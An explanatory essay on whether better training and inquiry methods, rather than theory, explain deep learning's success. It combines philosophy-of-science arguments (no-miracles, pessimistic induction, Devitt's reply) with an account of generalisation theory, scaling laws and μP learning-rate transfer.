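# Whether better methods explain deep learning's success and justify confidence in new AI systems

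## The question and the ideas it rests on

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers set up a large mathematical function and have a computer adjust the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The engineers do not write rules for the program to follow. Chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are all made this way. These systems have improved quickly, faster than researchers' understanding of why they work. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They think the mysteries are arguably deeper now than they were one or two decades ago.

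These researchers are optimistic about theory. They argue in their paper that a mathematical science of training is emerging, and they point to a few places where theory already helps, such as deciding how to allocate a given amount of computing. They also note that technology has often run ahead of science, as when the steam engine came before thermodynamics and helped prompt it.

If a theory of deep learning did not produce the field's success, better methods might have. Philosophers of science know this answer from an older dispute. Those who hold that current scientific theories are roughly true have to account for the many successful past theories that turned out to be false, and one of their replies is that scientists now have better methods. A similar reply for deep learning raises two separate questions: whether better methods explain why the systems succeed, and whether they give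 people good reason to trust a new system.

### A network that sorts tomatoes

Suppose a grower wants a program that classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe from photographs. The grower has 10,000 photographs, each of which an experienced picker has labeled 1 for ripe or 0 for unripe. An engineer sets 1,000 of them aside and works with the other 9,000.

The program will be a neural network, which is a function made by chaining many simple operations. The photograph enters as a list of its pixels' colour values. The first layer multiplies these values by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same to the output of the one before it. The last layer outputs one number between 0 and 1, which the engineer reads as the probability that the tomato is ripe. The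 arrangement of the layers is called the network's architecture. The network is written *f*(*x*; θ), where *x* is the photograph and θ stands for all the weights together.

At the start, the weights are random and the answers are worthless. To improve them, the engineer needs a measure of how wrong they are, called the loss. One simple choice is the squared difference between the answer and the label. If the network gives 0.7 for a ripe tomato, the loss on that photograph is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it gives 0.4 for an unripe one, the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The average of the two is 0.125. The engineer trains the network to reduce the average loss over all 9,000 photographs.

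Training is the repeated adjustment of the weights to lower the loss. For every weight the computer works out the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × ∇*L*(θ(old))

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, the list of slopes, and η is the learning rate, a step size the engineer chooses. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The computer updates all the weights at once and repeats this many thousands of times.

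Simon and colleagues stress that anyone who runs the training can record every weight, gradient and loss value. They say the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because a huge number of weights change together and each change depends on the others. The engineer can therefore watch the whole process and still be unable to explain why the finished network sorts tomatoes well.

A big enough network can achieve a low loss on the 9,000 photographs by memorising each one, much as a student can memorise the answers to last year's exam. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the network can sort new photographs well. To test this, the engineer sets aside 1,000 photographs as a held-out test set and uses them only after training. If the network sorts 970 of them correctly, the engineer has evidence of generalisation, which means performing well on inputs that were not used in training.

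The held-out photographs, though, came from the same greenhouse, camera and few weeks as the rest. Next spring the grower plants a yellow variety and moves the camera under electric lamps. Engineers call this a distribution shift, because the process that produces the photographs is no longer the one that produced the training data. The 97% score does not guarantee similar accuracy on the new photographs. The network may have learned signs of ripeness that yellow tomatoes share, or it may have learned to detect redness. Either could give the same test score on a red variety, and the difference would show only when the yellow fruit arrives.

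### Two arguments about the success of science

The dispute in the philosophy of science concerns things that nobody can see unaided, such as atoms, viruses and photons. Scientific realism is the view that well-established current theories are approximately true and that most of the unobservable things they posit exist. In *Realism/Anti-Realism*, Devitt limits this commitment to thoroughly tested theories, which excludes speculation at the frontier. He also limits it to most of what those theories posit, since no sensible realist thinks current science is free of mistakes, and excludes anything a theory posits without needing to. Devitt defines realism only as a claim that the unobservable things exist, but many realists add that science is mostly right about what those things are like.

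The best-known argument for realism starts from the fact that science works. *What Is "Realism"?* (Putnam, 1975) presents it as the typical realist's case. Physicists calculate with electrons and curved space-time, biologists reason about DNA, and their predictions come true. The realist argues that if electrons and DNA molecules exist, the natural explanation is that the theories are partly true accounts of how they behave, whereas if they don't exist, the correct predictions have no explanation. This is called the no-miracles argument, after a more famous line of Putnam's that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in Bastianelli, 2021, *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*).

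The critic Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, broke the reasoning into steps in order to attack it. With the claim about miracles written in as a premise, it goes like this:

1. Well-established scientific theories are successful: their predictions mostly come true, and people can use them to control what happens.
2. If those theories are approximately true, and the things they posit exist, such success is to be expected.
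3. No other explanation accounts for the success as well, and perhaps none accounts for it at all.
4. Therefore, probably, those theories are approximately true and the things they posit exist.

The no-miracles argument is an inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, so its premises do not guarantee its conclusion. People reason this way all the time. In *Scientific Realism*, Lyons borrows an example from Bas van Fraassen, a leading opponent of realism, in which someone hears scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, notices that cheese has gone missing, and concludes that there is a mouse. In the no-miracles argument, the success of theories is the evidence, and their truth is the explanation inferred from it.

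Much depends on what counts as success. Laudan deliberately defined it loosely, because a very strict standard would leave science with hardly any success to explain. He counted a theory as successful if it had worked well, led to confirmed predictions and explained a broad range of things. From the mid-1980s many realists also required novel predictions, a demand Lyons credits to the philosopher Alan Musgrave. In the strict version, a prediction is novel only if it concerns something nobody knew about when the theory was proposed. In a weaker version, it is enough that the theorist did not use the result to build the theory. The tomato network's predictions on the held-out photographs are novel in roughly this weaker sense.

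The best-known argument on the other side, which Putnam raised as a worry in the same 1975 paper, starts from the history of science. If each generation of scientists finds that the unobservable things its predecessors believed in do not exist, it is very hard to resist concluding that the next generation will say the same about electrons and genes. Putnam called this a meta-induction, an induction about science itself, and wanted an account of language that would block it.

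Laudan listed things that successful past theories posited but that no longer seem real. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy, the phlogiston that chemists once invoked, the caloric fluid that was supposed to be heat, and the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. In the most striking case, Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as waves in the ether led to the seemingly absurd prediction that a round disc would have a bright spot at the centre of its shadow. Physicists looked and found the spot, though they no longer believe in the ether. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central posits still seem real, one could find half a dozen whose posits do not.

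The argument that philosophers draw from such cases is the pessimistic induction:

1. Many past theories were successful, some of them for long periods.
2. Judged by present science, most of those theories were false about the unobservable world, and many of the things they posited do not exist.
3. Present theories are not in a relevantly better position than past theories were.
4. Therefore, probably, most present theories are also false about the unobservable world, however successful they are.

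Short versions of the argument leave out the premise that present theories are in no better position than past ones, but the inference from past to present depends on it. The philosopher Mary Hesse called this premise the principle of no privilege, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* discusses it at length. Devitt rejects it, arguing that scientists have become much better at finding out about unobservable things.

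Laudan's list also supports an argument that, unlike the inductive version, makes no prediction about the fate of present theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the philosopher Stathis Psillos's reconstruction of it. The argument assumes, for the sake of argument, that present theories are roughly true, which means that the past theories that conflict with them were not. Those past theories were still successful, so a theory can succeed without being roughly true, and the realist can no longer cite success as a sign of truth. Lyons also prefers to use the history to challenge the link between success and truth directly, and thinks the inductive version states the case poorly.

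### What needs explaining

"The success of science" covers several facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* mentions the success of current theories, of scientific methodology and of the history of modern science, and someone might explain one of these without explaining the others. This can cause trouble, as in an exchange over van Fraassen's alternative to the no-miracles argument. Van Fraassen proposed that the success of current theories is no more surprising than the survival of fit animals, because scientists throw out the theories that fail, so those that remain are successful. Devitt answers that this explains why people hold successful theories, but not what about a particular theory makes its predictions come true.

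The tomato example has the same gap. Suppose the engineer trains 200 networks and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. This selection explains why the grower ends up with a good network, but it doesn't explain what in that network's weights makes it better than the other 199.

Deep learning therefore raises at least three questions about "success" that can be confused with one another. One is why a given model (a trained network) succeeds. An answer would have to mention facts about both the network and tomatoes, for example that certain weights respond to a change of colour near the stem. Philosophers who apply the no-miracles argument to AI models are offering this type of answer.

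Another question is why the field keeps producing better models. Answering it requires a history of what changed and how much each change contributed. Between last year's photo sorter and this year's, the engineer may have changed the architecture, collected more photographs, rented more computers or learned something about how networks behave.

Another question is why anyone should believe claims about a model. The engineer says that the network will sort next season's crop with 97% accuracy, or that it sorts by ripeness rather than redness. A grower who asks why these claims should be believed is asking for evidence. A complete history of how tomato sorters improved could fail to provide that evidence, and so could the correct explanation of the network's success if nobody can check that it is correct.

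### Two kinds of method

When Devitt writes that scientific methods have improved, he means ways of finding out about the world, often with new instruments. In deep learning, "method" also has a second sense, so the two senses need separate names.

Training methods are the architectures, optimisers, data recipes and procedures that engineers use to build a system. (An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights; the formula above is the simplest one.) Methods of inquiry are the tests, experiments and analyses that people use to find out what a system does and why. The engineer changes the training method by doubling the number of photographs or lowering the learning rate. Photographing yellow tomatoes under the new lamps is inquiry, and so is painting an unripe tomato red to see whether the output jumps.

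"Better methods" can refer to methods for training networks or methods for studying how they work, and either kind can improve without the other. A new optimiser might cut the sorter's error rate from 3% to 2% without anyone learning what the network responds to. Testing the network with the painted tomato might show whether it relies on redness but leave its error rate unchanged.

Some procedures belong to both kinds. The 1,000 held-out photographs were meant for inquiry, to show how well a finished network generalises. Once the engineer uses them to pick the best of 200 networks, they also become part of the training method. They then measure generalisation less reliably, because the chosen network's score is probably due in part to luck with those particular photographs.

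## What has become of theories of why deep learning works

Better theory, rather than better methods, could explain deep learning's success if engineers build good networks because researchers understand how networks learn. A pessimist can reply that most theories of why networks generalise have disappointed. Some made no useful predictions about the networks engineers train, and others turned out to describe a simpler kind of network. Optimists point to a few recent results that do predict what happens in real training runs.

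### Classical bounds on the generalisation gap

Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of learning from samples. For the tomato sorter, the training error is the share of the 9,000 training photographs that it gets wrong. The true error is the probability that it gets a new photograph wrong, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the old ones. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. Nobody can calculate the true error directly, but theorists can prove upper limits on the gap, called generalisation bounds. (The bounds assume a common source, so they don't cover next spring's yellow tomatoes.)

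The classical bounds depend on capacity, which measures how flexibly a set of functions can fit data. The best-known measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the set of functions can label in every possible way. Suppose the grower measures only colour and softness, so that each tomato is a point on a graph. A program then separates ripe from unripe with a straight line. A line can split three well-placed points in all eight possible ways, but no set of four points can be split in every possible way. The VC dimension of these lines is therefore 3.

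Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between training error and true error is at most about √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the capacity and *n* is the number of training examples. For the straight line and 9,000 tomatoes, this is √(3/9,000), or about 0.018, so a line with a training error of 4% should have a true error below about 6%.

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain how this result supports a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. To guarantee a small gap, one should choose from a set of functions with low capacity. They stress that this simplicity is a property of the set, not of the function the program chooses. Counting adjustable numbers is a poor way to judge capacity. For example, the family of curves sin(α*x*) has one adjustable number but infinite capacity.

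The capacity of a neural network grows with its number of weights. Take an image classifier with a capacity of at least 1,000,000 and 50,000 training images. The bound on the gap between its training and test error is at least √(1,000,000/50,000) = √20, or about 4.5. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so neither can the gap, and the bound adds no information. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take at least 100 million images.

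The classical account could still be saved if training only ever reached a small, simple part of what the architecture could express. The effective capacity would then be low, which would explain why the networks generalise.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as ships and frogs, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that a ship might be labelled "frog", and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used with the correct labels. The random labels had nothing to do with the pictures, so a network could fit them only by memorising.

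They expected training to stall or slow substantially, but it took only slightly longer. These results are for one network, a small version of the Inception architecture with 1,649,402 weights. The regularisers, which are techniques meant to discourage overfitting, were cropping the pictures at random and shrinking the weights during training.

| Training labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
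|---|---|---|---|
| True | On | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | Off | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | Off | 100% | 9.78% |

On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without retuning. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2*n* + *d* weights to fit any labelling of *n* examples, where *d* is now the number of values in each input. For their cropped CIFAR-10 pictures, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the Inception network had.

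This counted against the classical account because the architecture, the training procedure and the number of pictures were the same for both kinds of label. With random labels the gap was about 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on things the two runs share must hold for both, so it must be at least that large and can't explain why the gap was only about 14 points with true labels and no regularisers. The argument also applies to uniform stability, a measure of how much a training procedure's result depends on any single example, because that measure ignores the labels too.

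Regularisers did not resolve the problem with this account, since the networks generalised fairly well without them. Turning them all off lowered test accuracy on ImageNet from 77.8% to 59.8%, but guessing would give 0.1%. Shrinking the weights did prevent one network, AlexNet, from fitting the random labels. Still, Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisers were unlikely to be the fundamental reason for generalisation.

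The experiment undermined the explanation that deep networks generalise because training picks from a simple set of functions, but it did not refute any theorem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the classical mathematics gives conditions that guarantee generalisation, and a network that fails to meet them may still generalise.

### Flat minima and compression

Other researchers looked for the explanation in the particular solution that training finds. One old idea, the flat-minima explanation, is that training tends to end at flat minima and that networks there generalise better. A minimum is a setting of the weights where the loss is low. It is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. A network that tolerates small changes doesn't need precise weights, which leaves less room for memorised detail.

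But flatness can change without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight *u*, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second weight *v*. Making *u* ten times larger and *v* ten times smaller leaves the output for every input the same, so the network generalises exactly as well as before. Yet the curvature of the loss in the direction of *v* becomes 100 times greater. Zhang and colleagues noticed a different problem in linear models, where all the solutions that fit the data perfectly have the same curvature, although some generalise much better than others.

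Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts that a solution's flatness depends on how the network is parameterised, but denies that the association between flatness and generalisation is an accident. Flatter solutions tend to be more compressible, and compressible solutions have better generalisation guarantees.

When an engineer computes each training step from the whole training set, the steepest curvature usually rises until it is near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. A simple bowl with curvature *s* shows why 2/η is the threshold. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*s*, so once *s* exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots and lands farther away than it started. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, and at a curvature of 250 the factor is −1.5. In a real network, the resulting oscillations push the weights toward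 flatter ground. Simon and colleagues report that researchers can now model whole training trajectories this way, but they list as an open question why lower curvature sometimes improves generalisation.

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby applied a different theory, the information bottleneck, to deep learning in 2017. According to this theory, a network generalises because its inner layers keep the information that helps predict the label and discard the rest. The tomato sorter would keep the colour of the fruit and discard the pattern of the leaves behind it.

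"Discard" is hard to define here. If the 9,000 photographs all produce different numbers in an inner layer, those numbers identify each photograph exactly. The layer then holds log₂ 9,000, or about 13, bits of information about which photograph it was, however well or badly the network generalises. To see compression, researchers must round the numbers or add noise, and the amount they measure depends on how they do this. Some networks use functions that flatten out for large values, which pushes many different numbers into the same rounded bin. This looks like compression even if the network has discarded nothing in particular. Simon and colleagues still expect some account of this kind to hold, but say that nobody has yet shown how the architecture and training process would carry out the compression.

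### A bound that works, and what it leaves unexplained

A different kind of compression gives the best reply to the random-label experiment. Wilson argues that researchers never needed to rethink generalisation, because bounds that could handle large networks had existed for decades. These bounds depend on how briefly one can describe the trained network, and not on how many other functions the architecture could have produced. In a simple version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

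true error ≤ training error + √[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the network. Nobody can compute the shortest description, but any compressed file gives an upper limit on it, provided that the engineer fixes the coding scheme in advance.

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on 50,000 images and compresses it to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.24. If the classifier were instead stored as 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each, the term would be about 19 and the bound would be useless. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who used a bound of this kind to show that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

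The formula also distinguishes a compressible network that learned from true labels from one that memorised random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had said a good measure should. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain those labels, and almost any such list takes about 166,000 bits. Substituting this for *K* gives a term of about 1.07, which makes the bound uninformative for that network, while it remains informative for the compressible one.

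Wilson's broader explanation is that networks are very flexible but biased towards simple solutions. Wilson shows that a polynomial with 150 powers of *x* behaves the same way if its training penalises the higher powers more heavily. It can fit pure noise, but it fits a straight line when the data follow one. Larger networks seem to be more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation is incomplete because the length of a description depends on the coding language. A function that is short in one language may be long in another, so the bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen language. They regard this as a substantial assumption about the data, which the name "Occam's razor" makes look like ordinary good method. Earlier attempts to define simplicity also had problems. Zhang and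 colleagues measured the norm, or overall size of the weights, in a model that reads handwritten digits. After they preprocessed the images, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved.

Both sides seem to be right about different things. The bound holds for any source of data, so an engineer with a small file and a low training error has a guarantee without knowing why the file is small. But someone who asks why networks trained on photographs generalise also wants to know why photographs allow such small files and why training produces them. The world may be simple in the relevant way, or people may collect and standardise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss both possibilities and endorse neither. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks tend towards compressible solutions.

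### Infinitely wide networks

Physicists often find a system easier to describe when they imagine it infinitely large, and some theorists have treated networks this way. If the width of a layer, which is the number of units in it, goes to infinity and the initial weights shrink in the usual proportion, one over the square root of the width, each weight barely changes during training. The output still changes a lot because so many tiny changes add up.

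Training then amounts to kernel regression, a much older method that predicts the label of a new photograph by combining the labels of the training photographs according to a fixed measure of similarity. The measure for these networks is the neural tangent kernel, which theorists can use to calculate the expected test error.

The theory's weakness is that the architecture and the initial weights determine which photographs count as similar, and training never changes this. A real tomato sorter may learn units that respond to colour near the stem, but an infinitely wide sorter of this kind can't. Simon and colleagues note that the theory often overestimates how much data a network needs because it leaves out this feature learning.

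Theorists kept the idea of an infinite-width limit. Several groups found that if they shrank the final layer's weights in proportion to one over the width, instead of one over its square root, the other weights had to move further to compensate and the network did learn features. They showed this first for shallow networks, and others extended it to any depth. The kernel still gives exact results in its own limit, and there is some evidence that it roughly describes fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing language model a little further.

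### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues cite these infinite limits as one of five lines of evidence for an emerging theory they call learning mechanics. They want it to resemble physics, with accurate predictions about averages rather than worst-case guarantees.

They also point to simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. Removing the non-linear steps from a deep network makes its output a linear function of its input, but its training is still complicated. Theorists have shown that such networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks often similarly learn simple functions before complex ones.

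Simple empirical laws are another line of evidence. The rule about curvature and 2/η is one, and the most famous are the scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data or training compute. A typical form is

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + *A*/*N*^α

where *N* is the number of weights, *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If α were 0.1, a model ten times larger would remove about a fifth of the loss above *L*∞.

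Scaling laws let engineers forecast a model's loss before training it, though its abilities are harder to forecast. As theory, the laws are incomplete because, like Kepler's laws before Newton, they describe a regularity without explaining it. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including the geometry of the data and the distribution of easy and hard subtasks, but no theory can yet reliably calculate the exponent α in advance for realistic networks. Simon and colleagues treat that calculation as a decisive test.

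Their remaining evidence comes from similarities between networks and from the study of training settings. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models seem to become more alike as the models improve. If very different networks converge, a simple explanation may cover them all. But the convergence is less certain than these results suggest, because recent work shows that it depends heavily on how one measures similarity. The study of training settings has produced a prediction that engineers use.

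### Predicting the best learning rate

Engineers choose the learning rate by trying several values and keeping the best. This takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights, so they would like to find the best value on a small model and use it on the large one.

Simply copying the learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one fails because the effect of each step grows with width. If a layer has *n* units, each unit in the next layer adds up *n* terms, each a weight times an incoming value. Adam, a common optimiser, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. If the incoming values are around 1 in size and all the moves push the sum in the same direction, one step changes the sum by about *n* × η. With η = 0.001, that is about 0.26 at width 256 and about 8.2 at width 8,192, so a learning rate that suited the narrow network would disrupt the wide one's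 training. To keep the change at 0.26, the engineer must divide the learning rate by 32, the factor by which the width grew.

Other layers need different rules. The first layer of a language model, called the embedding, looks up a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. It doesn't add up *n* terms, so its learning rate should stay the same as the network widens. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived a set of such rules for every layer, called the maximal update parameterization, or μP, from the infinite-width limit in which networks learn features. The derivation implies that, under these rules, the best base learning rate for a narrow network will also be nearly the best for a wide one, a prediction that could easily have been false.

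Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tested it. They trained image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192, using plain gradient steps, for which the same reasoning gives different factors. The best learning rate shifted about tenfold under the standard scheme, and the narrowest network's best value worked very badly on the widest. Under μP, the best learning rate stayed the same. They then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run.

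This is probably the clearest practical success of deep learning theory, but the theory's explanation of why it works has held up less well. The calculation above assumed that all the moves push the sum in the same direction. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this in language models and found that the assumptions about alignment hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, the wide network's updates need to be as large relative to its weights as the narrow network's, but μP makes them smaller.

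Learning rates transferred well anyway if engineers also used a certain form of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Kosson and colleagues explain that, in the long run, this shrinkage balances the weights' growth, and the size of each update relative to the weights settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay. When μP divides η by 32, this form of weight decay multiplies λ by 32. The product stays the same, so the long-run relative updates do too, and μP's scaling is cancelled. Kosson and colleagues conclude that the scaling mainly helps by giving wide networks smaller updates early in training, and they could largely reproduce its benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start.

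Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, also tested which parts of μP matter. They compared it with a standard scheme that already reduces every layer's learning rate as the network widens, and tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between the two schemes. Almost all of μP's benefit came from its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. When they made only that change to the standard scheme, hyperparameters transferred about as well as under μP.

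Theorists are now correcting the account. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proof by Hayou that, under μP, the best learning rate settles to a fixed value as linear networks widen. According to *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026), the best learning rate also has to settle faster than the network's performance does for a small model's value to be a good guide in practice. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) mentions work that replaces the mistaken assumption about alignment with a calculation that is very accurate when training includes weight decay.

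### How far this resembles the pessimistic induction

The pessimistic induction starts from theories that succeeded and later proved false. Most of the theories above were not successful, even by Laudan's loose standard. Classical capacity bounds never predicted the test error of a deep network. The flat-minima and information-bottleneck accounts were conjectures about a mechanism, supported by some suggestive measurements. Researchers in any young field drop or revise such conjectures, and this adds little to the case that successful theories usually turn out false.

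Much of the mathematics has also survived, unlike caloric and phlogiston. The theorem about capacity is still true and useful for linear models. The neural tangent kernel correctly describes a kind of network that engineers rarely build. In both cases, the mathematics failed only as an explanation of ordinary deep networks.

μP is a closer parallel. Like Fresnel's theory of light, it led to a surprising prediction that came true, although one of the assumptions behind it was false. Realists usually answer such cases by arguing that some part of the old theory was right and that this part produced the success. With the ether, they have to argue this from historical records. With μP, researchers can remove one part at a time and train the network again. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred when the relative changes in a layer's output stayed the same across widths. That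 had been μP's aim all along, and the mistake was in the assumption about how to achieve it. This favours the realist's answer, at least in this one case.

Researchers have offered several explanations of why networks generalise, and closer study has found a serious gap in each. A pessimist can still argue, more modestly, that the current favourite, a preference for simple solutions, may well prove to have one too. This record is a fair reason for caution, though it would be a weaker one if researchers had become much better at testing such explanations. Simon and colleagues think researchers have, because experiments on networks are quick and cheap to run.

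The field's youth also doesn't help those who credit theory with deep learning's success. Devitt asks realists to believe only thoroughly tested theories, and no general theory of deep learning meets that standard yet. Even the best local theory, Yang and Hu's μP, was published in 2021, after engineers had already trained GPT-3.

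## The argument that better methods, not better theories, explain success

Engineers built most of today's networks without a good theory of why they work, so better methods are the natural alternative explanation of their success. Devitt appeals to better methods in his reply to the pessimistic induction, but he does so to defend scientific theories, and deep learning has few established theories to defend. How much of his reply applies to deep learning depends on the details of his argument.

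### Devitt's reply to the pessimist

Devitt supposes, for the sake of argument, that past theories got the unobservable world badly wrong. This would show that present theories are failing in the same way if scientists were no better at finding out about unobservable things than they used to be, but he thinks they are much better. They have been improving for two or three centuries, often because new technologies gave them new instruments. An eighteenth-century chemist could burn a sample and weigh what was left, while a chemist today can also measure the masses of its molecules.

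Written out in steps, the reply is:

1. The failure of past theories is good evidence that present theories fail too only if scientists are no better at finding out about unobservable things now than they were then.
2. Scientists have much better methods and instruments now, so they probably are better at it.
3. Therefore, the failure of past theories is not good evidence that present theories fail too.

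This conclusion removes a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that present theories are true. Devitt argues for their truth mainly from their success. Wray (2016), in *Method and Continuity in Science*, attributes to him the bolder claim that better methods best explain why current theories succeed and why they are superior to the ones they replaced. The two claims are compatible if better methods lead scientists to truer theories, which make better predictions. Someone who credits deep learning's success to methods and not theories has to explain that success without truer theories as the intermediate step.

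Devitt's reply also implies that scientists should have become right more often about which unobservable things exist. His "success ratio" compares how many of the unobservable things posited at some time definitely exist, judged by present science, with how many definitely don't or are doubtful. Suppose scientists in 1800 posited ten things, of which three exist, five don't and two are doubtful. The success ratio for 1800 is 3 to 7. If six of the ten things posited in 1900 exist, the ratio for 1900 is 6 to 4. Devitt expects the real ratio to have risen as methods improved. If it has, a poor ratio two centuries ago would not matter much. A critic would have to show both that scientists were nearly always wrong and that they have not become right more often. Devitt thinks this very unlikely, though he offers no count of his own.

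Such a count would be hard to do fairly. It would use present science to judge which posits exist, and the newest posits are part of present science, so they would pass almost automatically, even if some of them don't exist. A fairer count would judge the posits of 1800 by the science of 1850, and those of 1900 by the science of 1950.

### Why a long list of failures can mislead

Devitt also questions whether we can infer much about present theories from a long list of failed ones. He draws on what the philosopher Marc Lange called the turnover fallacy. False theories get replaced much more often than true ones, so they make up more of the list.

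In a hypothetical field, scientists always hold ten posits. Eight are true, and scientists keep them. The other two are false, and every decade scientists replace them with two new false ones.

| Decades | Posits ever held | False posits among them | True posits at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 (20%) | 8 of 10 |
| 5 | 18 | 10 (56%) | 8 of 10 |
| 10 | 28 | 20 (71%) | 8 of 10 |

A historian who lists everything the field believed in over ten decades will find that most of it was false, even though 80% of the field's posits were true at every moment. Devitt concludes that to cast doubt on present theories, the pessimist must show that most posits were false at most past times, which is harder than collecting examples.

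Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, denies that the pessimistic induction commits this fallacy once its purpose is understood, so realists still have to show that one of its premises is false. The imaginary field suggests why the list might matter even so. If all 28 posits belonged to successful theories, 20 of them were false despite that success, which is awkward for anyone who treats success alone as a sign of truth. A realist could answer that the true posits lasted and the false ones did not. But false theories can also last a long time, as the earth-centred system of astronomy did from the second century to the seventeenth.

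The failed explanations of why networks generalise call for the same caution, since weak conjectures in a young field turn over quickly.

A different worry is that methods can improve without becoming good enough. Park (2017), in *Justifying the Special Theory of Relativity with Unconceived Methods*, reports this objection from Florian Müller and Mario Alai, who both accept that present theories explain and predict more than past ones did. A success ratio could rise from 1:9 to 3:7, a large improvement, and most posits would still be false. According to Ruhmkorff's review of Wray's book *Resisting Scientific Realism*, Wray points out that earlier scientists also knew their theories were more accurate than their predecessors' and rested on more precise observations. Later scientists revised or rejected those theories anyway.

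Devitt's partial answer is that if methods have not improved fast enough to support full realism, realists can retreat to the claim that a high proportion of well-established posits exist. But establishing that proportion requires knowing how often claims made with the newer methods turn out to be right, not just that the methods have improved.

### Applying the reply to deep learning

Devitt was writing about the natural sciences, not AI. Applying his reply to deep learning requires combining it with what others have written about the field, and none of the writers cited here makes the combined argument. That argument has two versions, because training methods and methods of inquiry can improve separately.

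One version explains why the systems have improved:

1. Deep learning systems have become much more capable.
2. Over the same period, training methods improved a great deal, while theory gave engineers little help.
3. Therefore, better methods explain more of the improvement than better theories do.

The other is about whether to believe what researchers say about their systems:

1. Many past claims about what AI systems do, and why, turned out to be false.
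2. Researchers now have much better methods of inquiry than the ones behind those claims.
3. Therefore, the past failures are not a good reason to distrust present claims, and present claims deserve more confidence.

The end of this conclusion goes further than Devitt's reply, which only blocks an argument for distrust.

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the best support for the explanatory version in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Nguyen divides rigor into three kinds. Conceptual rigor means using basic terms, such as "intelligence" and "understanding", clearly. Epistemic rigor turns findings into scientific knowledge that other people can reproduce, use to predict new results, and explain. Operational rigor is the testing, monitoring and design work that makes a system meet a set standard in practice.

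Aircraft engineers test their designs too, but they also know from well-understood theory the limits on how an aircraft can behave. AI engineers often have no such theory. Nguyen writes that in AI, operational rigor "is not derived from prior understanding; it substitutes for it". AI engineers agree on a set of tasks and a score, compare methods by that score, refine the ones that raise it and drop the rest. Because they use the same score to assess a system and to improve it, they can make progress without knowing why a change helped. Nguyen contrasts this with medicine, where practical and ethical limits rule out such rapid trial and error.

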